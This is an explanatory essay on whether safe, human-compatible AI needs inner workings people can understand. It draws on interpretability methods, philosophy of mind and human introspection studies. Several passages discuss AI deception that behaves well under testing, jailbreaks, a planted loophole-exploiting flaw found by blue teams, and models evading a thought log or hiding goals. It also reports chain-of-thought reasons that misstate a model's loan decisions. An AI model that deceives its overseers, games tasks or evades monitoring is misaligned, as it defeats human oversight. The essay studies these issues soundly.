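# Does Human-Compatible AI Need Inner Workings That People Can Understand?

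## The claim, and three ways to read it

Interpretability is the practice of explaining what an AI system is doing in terms that people can understand, which is roughly how the philosopher David Chalmers defines it in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some researchers and philosophers hold that a system can be safe, trustworthy or a good partner to people only if people can explain its inner workings in the vocabulary they use for themselves, such as beliefs, goals, reasons and familiar concepts. Others think good behaviour is enough, or expect that advanced systems will not fit that vocabulary. Much of the dispute now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because experimenters can examine their inner workings and test parts of the claim.

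### How a language model computes

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer does arithmetic on them, mostly multiplication by stored numbers called weights. At every token position the model keeps a running list, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer this list holds little more than the identity of the token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.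 An activation is the list of numbers at one point in this process, such as the residual stream at the fortieth token after the twentieth layer.

A language model's weights are set in training, not written by hand. A computer compares the model's predictions with real text and repeatedly adjusts billions of weights to make the next prediction slightly better. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers write that the resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". They can print every weight and repeat any computation exactly, and still not know why it gives a good answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but can't explain how the whole behaves.

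Researchers still disagree about how opaque neural networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most single neurons (the small computing units of a network) in models of up to trillions of weights. Even if this holds, much work remains, because a single answer depends on a great many neurons acting together.

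### One refusal, described several ways

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes Lucie, who needs a mortgage to buy a house but doesn't get one after an AI system assesses her. Suppose the system is a language model that reads her application and answers "approve" or "refuse".

At the lowest level, the refusal is arithmetic. The model converts the application into a few hundred lists of numbers, its layers multiply them, and at the end "refuse" scores 7.1 and "approve" scores 6.4. This description is complete, and anyone with a computer could use it to reproduce the answer, but Lucie would learn nothing from it.

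A description of the algorithm gives the procedure that the arithmetic carries out. Perhaps the system estimates what share of Lucie's income the repayments would take, adds to that figure for postcodes it treats as risky, and refuses the loan if the result is above a threshold. A less ambitious description lists the concepts that were active while the model processed the application (low income, this postcode), without explaining how they combined. The highest-level description attributes a belief and a goal to the system, which refuses because it believes that Lucie will not repay and aims to avoid bad loans. Philosophers call believing and wanting propositional attitudes, because each is a stance towards a statement, here "Lucie will repay". Chalmers's "propositional interpretability" is the project of finding such attitudes in machines.

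In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed a similar set of levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. Marr distinguished a computation's physical implementation, its algorithm and representations, and its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation. The difficulty starts at the next level, with its algorithm and representations.

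A "representation" here means an internal state that stands for something, such as a city, a number or a threat. Numbers inside a model correlate with many things, so correlation alone is a poor test of representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from earlier philosophical work. An activation represents Lucie's income only if an observer could recover her income from it, the model does its task worse once that information is erased, and the activation can misrepresent her income. Researchers can easily test the last condition by inserting the pattern that goes with a high income while the model reads a poor applicant's form, then checking whether the model treats the applicant as rich.

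Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of this sort on Claude. Researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but a pattern linked to "spider" became active partway through the layers. When the researchers swapped it for the pattern linked to "ant", Claude answered 6.

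Models also represent things that are less familiar to people. The July 2026 paper lists states that stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation and being in a test, but also for the part of speech of the current word and the number of characters in a line of text. People don't cite the length of a line to explain their actions. A complete and accurate list of a model's representations could therefore still give most readers nothing they would call a reason.

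Laboratories face the choice of level in practice. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 the team had shifted its priorities towards nearer-term safety work and towards describing a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction.

### Dennett's three stances

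The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system need not contain a belief for a description in terms of beliefs to be right. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would work from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player relies on knowing what each part or line of the program is for, and assumes that it does its job. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means ascribing certain information and goals to the computer, working out the most rational move given both, and expecting that move.

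This doesn't require the computer to really have beliefs. Dennett argues that the prediction is the same whether we say it has beliefs, "belief-analogues" or information. A player who thinks it improper to treat the computer this way can stop "and accept its checkmates". The choice of stance depends on the task. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine with the design stance, and someone repairing it with the physical stance.

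As Dennett acknowledges, the intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed for its goals, so predictions based on it fail wherever the design is flawed. If we treat Lucie's lender as rationally avoiding bad loans, we would predict that a higher income helps her, but not that an irrelevant phrase in her application could change the decision.

The design stance is also harder to apply to trained networks than to the chess program, which programmers had written down. A language model's arithmetic is available, but there is no record of what its parts are for, because nobody decided that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should study such systems as biologists study organisms, by splitting a behaviour into sub-functions, finding the part that performs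 each, and intervening to check. On this view, researchers have to work out what the parts do before they can use the design stance.

### What "human-compatible" means

The best-known use of the phrase is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell restates the book's three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it begins uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The simplest mathematical version is a game between one person and one robot, in which the robot must maximise a payoff that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. One result is that a robot unsure of the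 person's preferences has no incentive to stop the person from switching it off.

Russell's principles don't mention interpretability. They involve the machine learning about people's preferences, whereas interpretability is about people learning how the machine works. Russell raised the matter later on separate grounds, telling CNN in 2023 that it is impossible to tell whether large language models are safe because no one truly understands how they work. "Human-compatible", in Russell's sense, means serving human preferences and deferring to human control. The definition leaves open whether a machine can do that if people can't understand its inner workings.

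### Strong, middle and weak

The claim that legible insides are required has at least three readings, and they differ a good deal in cost.

On the strong reading, the system itself must compute with representations that people can understand. To assess Lucie's application, it would have to represent quantities such as income and debt in a way a loan officer would recognise, and compute its answer only from those representations.

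The middle reading allows the system to compute in any way, as long as a faithful translation into human terms is available. The lender might rely on a statistical blend of four hundred features that no banker has a word for. That is acceptable if someone can accurately say that, in Lucie's case, the blend amounted to unstable income.

The weak reading requires only reasons that reliably predict what the system does. Suppose the reason given for refusing a loan is that "the repayments would exceed 40% of income". If that reason separates the refusals from the approvals, and still does when someone alters the applications, then under this reading it does not matter how the system reached its decisions. This reading will suit anyone content with the intentional stance.

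In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. The weak reading requires only behavioural faithfulness, while the middle reading also requires explanatory faithfulness. The word "faithful" without a qualifier is best kept for the explanatory kind.

Even the weak reading rules things out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one feature of an application at a time and compared the decisions with the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the loan task, one sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more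 often, over 2,500 applications. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern for one applicant and said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio for the other. The effect is small, but the ratio does not explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both applications. Arcuschin and colleagues found this without access to the model's activations.

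*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a mortgage experiment that further challenges the weak reading. The models treated applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names alike, but a difference between the two groups persisted inside the models. When the researchers fed that difference back in at sensitive layers, decisions changed. An explanation that mentioned only credit history would fit the original decisions well but miss the internal difference. A defender of the weak reading can fairly reply that good reasons should also account for behaviour under tampering and hostile prompts. But somebody then has to know which conditions to try, and looking inside the model is one way to find them.

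### Required for what?

People who say AI must be understandable often don't say what the understanding is for. Three purposes come up repeatedly, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

One is preventing harm. Kästner and Crook point out that a complex system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and they therefore call knowledge of how its parts work together a "necessary complementary strategy". Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem, but researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. The example supports looking inside a model, but it gives less support to describing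 models in terms of beliefs and goals, because the explanation is about what certain neurons respond to and is meant for engineers.

Lucie is a different audience, who wants a justification she can check, dispute or act on. A diagram of neurons would not help her. Chalmers likewise distinguishes explanations for the people a decision affects from explanations for scientists. Whether the bank owes her more when a machine decides than when a human loan officer does is a separate dispute.

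The remaining purpose is working together. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on the design of joint human-AI systems, requires, among other things, that people and AI agents have compatible representations of their tasks, their roles, the outcomes they want and each other's limits. Without them, the system may fail to respond to human reasons. Partners have to anticipate each other as they work, so an explanation afterwards comes too late. The strong reading has some appeal here, although compatible representations need not be identical. For example, two people can agree on a route when one thinks in street names and the other in landmarks.

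Whatever the purpose, "only if" means that legibility is necessary, so a single safe system that nobody can read would refute the claim. Legibility could be necessary but not sufficient. For example, Lucie's lender might have the legible goal of turning away everyone from her postcode. Legibility could also be useful without being necessary. If researchers caught a fault by looking inside a system, that shows only that legibility is useful, unless no other method would have caught the fault.

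Understandable inner workings might be necessary for a machine to be safe, or only for people to know that it is safe. Russell's remark to CNN supports the second possibility. An opaque machine might satisfy all three of his principles, but a regulator deciding whether to license it would still need some other reason to trust it, such as a long record of testing or a proof about its design.

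## The case for being able to read a machine's beliefs and goals

A regulator who cannot read a machine can still test it. The main argument for legible inner workings starts from the situations that the tests leave out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet.
2. What the system does in the other situations depends on its goals and its model of the world.
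3. People can judge goals and models of the world only in terms they grasp.
4. So people can know how the system will behave outside the tests only if its goals and its model of the world are available in those terms.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and to national security, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. In *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu describe internal transparency as "not optional" and want developers to build it into a system's architecture. Their position goes further than the argument's conclusion, which requires only a faithful translation and so supports the middle reading rather than the strong one.

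### What tests leave out

The first premise is true, but how much it matters depends on how the untested situations differ from the tested ones. Suppose the bank tries 10,000 applications on Lucie's lender and finds no unfair refusals. If future applications come from the same mix, the bank can be about 95% confident that unfair refusals are rarer than 3 in 10,000, which is good enough for many purposes. That estimate no longer holds once a new kind of applicant appears or somebody designs an application to fool the model. Amodei makes this point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and developers discover one only by trying it.

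Deception is harder to test for, because a system that aims to deceive its developers has a reason to behave well in tests. A longer record of good behaviour therefore adds little. Amodei compares relying on behaviour here to asking people whether they are terrorists. In a 2025 essay, Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real-world conditions, as opposed to somewhat artificial experiments. The essay attributes this to opacity too, since researchers couldn't catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That may be right, but there would also be no solid evidence if models weren't deceiving anyone or seeking power.

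The essay's most direct support for examining a model's inner workings is an exercise at Anthropic. A "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools help find this kind of flaw, but not that they are necessary to find it.

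### Why a list of active concepts is not enough

If a machine's goals and world models matter, an observer needs to know what form they take inside it. Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the observer must recover whole propositional attitudes, such as a belief or desire together with its content, and that anything less leaves out the information most important for safety.

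Suppose researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts doesn't show which. The researchers need to know the proposition, the whole statement that the concepts make up.

Knowing which proposition a system represents is not enough to know its beliefs and goals. A system that represents "a war has broken out" might believe it, want it, give it a probability of one in four, or suppose it to work out what would follow. In Chalmers's other example, which could apply to Lucie's bank, a system might believe that lenders often refuse members of a certain group, or it might have those refusals as a goal. The representation of the group and the refusals could be the same in both cases.

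The second premise also requires both beliefs and goals. If we know only that Lucie's lender aims to avoid bad loans, we can't predict that it will refuse her. We also need to know that it considers her a bad risk. Chalmers links the two with the principle that a system that desires something will take actions it believes will bring it about. This is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If so, a system that didn't follow the principle even roughly would have no beliefs or desires to read.

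### The thought log

Chalmers's practical goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. A second program would write the log from facts about the system's computation and perhaps its surroundings. For a chess program, a few lines of the log might list the goal of winning this game, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller version would also record the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

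A complete log of a machine's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, would be endless. A machine that believes Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, logging only the most significant ones, or letting people search for the ones they care about. Active attitudes would be found in a network's activations, while standing attitudes, which persist when inactive as a person's belief about Paris does during sleep, would be found in its weights.

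Each way of shortening the log has a drawback. A log of active attitudes made during testing will not contain a harmful goal that becomes active only in rare circumstances. The first premise applies to the log as much as to the tests, so the log would have to keep running after release. A log of standing attitudes would not distinguish a network that had stored a fact from one that could work it out from something else, though the two might behave differently under time pressure or when a step in the reasoning goes wrong.

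Philosophers were writing about this task long before language models existed. Donald Davidson named it "radical interpretation" in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later with an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system and must work out his beliefs, desires and language from that. Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour. That interpreter could at best meet the weak reading of the claim about AI, while Lewis's has the kind of evidence that the middle reading calls for.

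Lewis did not think that anyone would face the problem in practice, because nobody has that much information about a person's brain. We nearly have that much about an AI system, so Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

The interpreter would still need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most philosophical theories of this rely on one or both of two ideas. The first is information, where a state represents cats if it is reliably active when cats are present. The second is use, where a state represents cats if it leads the system to act or talk in ways that concern cats. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves more than one interpretation open. Nobody has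 a complete theory, and Chalmers expects work on thought logging to take decades.

### What three methods could log

Chalmers judged the main interpretability methods against this standard in January 2025. He relied on results from 2021 to 2024, which are now dated but still show what a thought log requires.

Causal tracing is a method for locating where a network stores a fact. In the best-known example, from 2022, Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer changed, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By adjusting that layer, researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome and advise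 people to fly there to see it. But when they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit fell short of giving it a new belief. Causal tracing also handles only one fact at a time, chosen beforehand, and has not recorded goals or probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off a network's activations. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, a black piece stood on square e4. When they altered the activations to indicate a white piece there, the network chose moves better suited to a white piece, which is good evidence that it was using the information. In 2024 Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, countries, and which name goes with which country. Their system could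 then produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each statement.

To train a probe, though, someone must already know which statements are true. That is easy for a board game but hard for most of what people discuss with a chatbot. These probes also detect only belief-like states. A probe for goals would need examples of the system with and without a given goal, and nobody can label those examples without independent knowledge of the system's goals.

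A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. It doesn't need a set of statements in advance. The few entries that aren't zero, called features, often match recognisable concepts. The largest autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were nonzero at any time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although the interpretations came from Claude itself.

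Researchers could use such a tool to keep a log of concepts, but this brings back the problem of "kill" and "humans". Features can mislead in other ways too. One was active when Claude was sycophantic, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone flattery as a goal. The features also left out many concepts. Only just over half of London's boroughs had their own feature, and Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic had found 30 million.

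By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had moved on to circuits, which are groups of interacting features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and that feature together with "capital" activates "Austin". A circuit like this shows the steps of a computation, but it doesn't mark any of them as a belief or a goal. Sparse autoencoders have also lost some of their appeal. Sengupta and colleagues report that the features these autoencoders find vary from one training run to the next, and that other methods often locate circuits better on a benchmark called MIB. They also cite work suggesting that several mechanistic explanations of the same behaviour can be equally valid. If that is also true of beliefs and goals, there may be no single correct thought log for a system.

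Newer methods come closer to the format Chalmers wanted. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into whole sentences that nobody has to choose beforehand. A model's chain of thought is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals, but it is often wrong about the model's reasons. In 2025, Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Do machines have beliefs to read?

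The most obvious objection to a thought log is that machines have no thoughts. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" lead people to see language models as more human-like than they are. Philosophers still disagree on the question. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "inflationists" for people who accept at least some everyday psychological descriptions of language models, and critically examine the arguments meant to debunk such descriptions.

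Chalmers avoids the dispute by lowering the requirements for having beliefs and goals. A thermostat has no mind, but it has a state that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and a setting that makes 70 the target. A log could record "generalised" attitudes like these without anyone having to decide whether the system has a mind. Chalmers's more recent *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems people talk to as having "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour supports interpreting it as having the belief. This makes the attitudes easy to ascribe, but it weakens the case for looking inside the system. If behaviour determines what a system quasi-believes, an observer can in principle find out from behaviour alone, and behavioural tests are again the main evidence.

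Another version of the objection is that, although machines could have beliefs, language models may not have stable ones, since they give different answers to different users and prompts. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. Representing the world accurately helps a system predict text, so training may produce states that function as beliefs even though no one designed them. Whether it does is largely an empirical question. The evidence for goals is weaker, which matters because the argument for legibility depends on goals at least as much as on beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that language models meet the key conditions for having representations, but finds the evidence for stable goals and plans inconclusive.

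### Are belief and desire the right terms?

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as crude notions from everyday psychology, which a mature science may replace. They could suit AI systems even worse than they suit people. Chalmers agrees that researchers may need to refine the categories or invent new ones, but he expects them to keep something close to goals and models of the world, because both people and machines are hard to explain without them. The new categories could include states that resemble maps more than sentences, and some propositions might need new notation.

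This reply affects the third premise. It is nearly a truism that people can judge things only in terms they understand, but these need not be the terms they use to describe themselves. Engineers understood why CLIP misclassified the labelled apple without attributing beliefs to it. People can also learn new terms. Whether they could learn all the terms needed to describe an advanced system is a separate question, about concepts that people lack. If researchers do develop a refined vocabulary for machine attitudes, the log might be adequate for a safety team but useless to Lucie.

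### Is the algorithm enough?

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its answer to any input without mentioning beliefs or goals. Chalmers accepts this, and also accepts that algorithmic explanations will often give better predictions than explanations based on beliefs and goals. But in his view, people can rarely follow algorithmic explanations, which also miss generalisations and don't give the system's reasons.

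The last of these matters most for the argument. Predicting by calculation requires an input, so each prediction is one more test. Lucie's bank could calculate the lender's answer to every application it thought of and still not know the answers to those it hadn't thought of. For those it needs a generalisation, and a statement of the system's goals could be one.

List gives a related reason for preferring the higher level. If someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee, we explain this by their intention to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of every neuron is too fine-grained to explain the vote in this way, because many slightly different brain states would also have raised the arm. Similarly, a machine's goal might explain its behaviour across many situations in which the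 underlying numbers differ.

A goal isn't the only thing that can do this, however. Researchers learned enough about CLIP's neurons to make errors like the one with the apple easy to predict. To prove that beliefs and goals are indispensable, a defender of the argument would have to show that mechanical explanations like this are not enough for the systems that worry us most. That is plausible for a system that plans, because it can reach one goal by many different routes, but neither Chalmers nor Amodei demonstrates it. Chalmers's own claim is much weaker than the argument's conclusion. He calls a thought log "one very useful tool" and says a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade it.

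### Designing a machine that has reasons

List argues that people who want explanations in terms of beliefs and goals have a reason to build systems that fit such explanations, rather than only search for the right description of an existing system. These systems would have stable internal states that work like beliefs and goals and affect what the system does.

The argument relies on the idea that people who ask why usually want a contrast explained, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction when it could have stopped. Answering this means treating the car as having had two options and chosen one because of some aim. List holds that a system has free will if it is an agent with goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own mental or mental-like states. The demand for explanation therefore pushes designers towards machines that have free will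 in this modest sense. Unlike Dennett, List takes the success of such explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists, and not as what makes it an agent by definition.

This is closer to the strong reading than anything in Chalmers, because it would require changing the machine and not only our description of it. The argument gives designers a reason to build such machines if they want this kind of explanation, but it does not show that other machines are unsafe. A lender with stable goals is easier to understand, but if its goals are bad, it will also pursue them more steadily. Amodei worries mainly about systems that seek power, and a system can hardly do that for long without stable goals.

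### Do AI systems fail because of their goals?

The second premise is that a system's behaviour is coherent enough for goals to explain it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing something unintended or by doing a different thing each time.

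The study gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Total error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The study calls the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model picks the same wrong option every time, to 1, when all of the error is scatter.

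In the coding tasks, each attempt counts as 1 if the model's program passes a given check and 0 if it fails. If the program passes in 15 of 30 attempts, the total error is 0.5, with bias and variance contributing 0.25 each, so error-incoherence is 0.5. If it passes in 27 of 30, the total error drops to 0.1, but variance accounts for 0.09 of that, so error-incoherence rises to 0.9. For a single check, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a more reliable model's errors count as more "incoherent".

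Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, on science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 coding tasks and a set of questions about AI safety. In all of these, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Because long reasoning tends to go with hard questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much more incoherent, so neither the difficulty of the question nor a difference in accuracy explains the result.

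The results for model size are mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones, while on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably. From these findings, the researchers predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

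Critics objected to that step. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), points out that a system with almost no error can still score as highly incoherent, and asks why this should reassure anyone. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the single score covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. In replies to RobertM, members of the team agreed that they had overstated some of the implications and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. They stood by the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding.

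That finding counts against a simple version of the second premise. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two options on almost every attempt, so a log showing a settled attitude to disconnection would be wrong. But the study could measure errors only where there was a definite right answer, and it did not look for hidden goals. A model that concealed a goal and behaved well in all 30 attempts would add nothing to either bias or variance. The researchers also believe that their tasks rewarded what they were meant to reward, so the results don't cover models that pursue a badly chosen goal they learned in training.

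A model that behaves differently between attempts may also have a clear goal within each one. It might single-mindedly exploit a loophole in one attempt and do the task as intended in the next, and the study would count the difference as variance. The team acknowledged that it had not examined whether errors within a single attempt are correlated. If they are, people could still use a thought log kept during each attempt to predict what the model will do next, but they could not use a list of its goals made once, before release.

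## How well people know their own minds

People can't say what their own neurons are doing, but they can explain themselves by telling others what they believe, want and intend. Families and loan offices rely on such explanations. Both sides of the dispute about AI can use this fact. One side can argue that a machine should be describable in the same terms, because that is how people come to trust each other. The other can argue that we should ask no more of a machine than people can offer, which is a rough account that may be wrong. Both arguments depend on how accurately people describe their own minds.

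### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports the most famous evidence. Nisbett and Wilson, posing as consumer researchers, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

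The experimenters knew more about the choice than the shoppers did, because they had controlled what differed between the options. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same logic in their loan experiment with language models. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The experimenters chose some pairs to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

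People also name causes that had no effect. In a third study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they are usually judging what would plausibly cause behaviour of that kind, not observing what caused it. They base these judgments on theories they share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may be reporting why people generally enjoy parties.

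If this is right, a stranger with the same theories should explain a person's judgement as well as that person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant and rate her. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants, who had not seen the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions.

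For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the women's reports were much less accurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a strict test of self-knowledge, in which a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

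### What the early studies left open

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A planted cause is also rarely the only one. Since 10% of students gave the expected answers without prompting, about half of those who gave them after memorising the pairs would probably have done so anyway, and their explanations, such as "my mother uses Tide", could well be true.

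Critics soon objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. They also reanalysed the job-applicant data and found evidence that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that researchers have misread the stocking study by confusing a decision process with the causes acting on it. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the last pair because it felt softer, without knowing why it felt softer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but if a loan officer honestly reports that Lucie's application "felt risky", she still needs to know whether her postcode caused that feeling.

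The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance, as estimated from the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44.

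Morris and colleagues also applied the outsider test. They showed observers all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how well they worked out what had mattered to that participant. The observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants knew something about their choices that a motivated observer could not work out from the choices alone.

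These conditions favoured self-knowledge, because the features were laid out in a table, the stakes were low, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues warn that people may do worse when influences are less explicit, or when they would rather not know about their own social biases. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

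### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows an error across a group, but not which individual shoppers were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify individual errors. Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

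Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. A few participants, though, kept some trace of their real decision and gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

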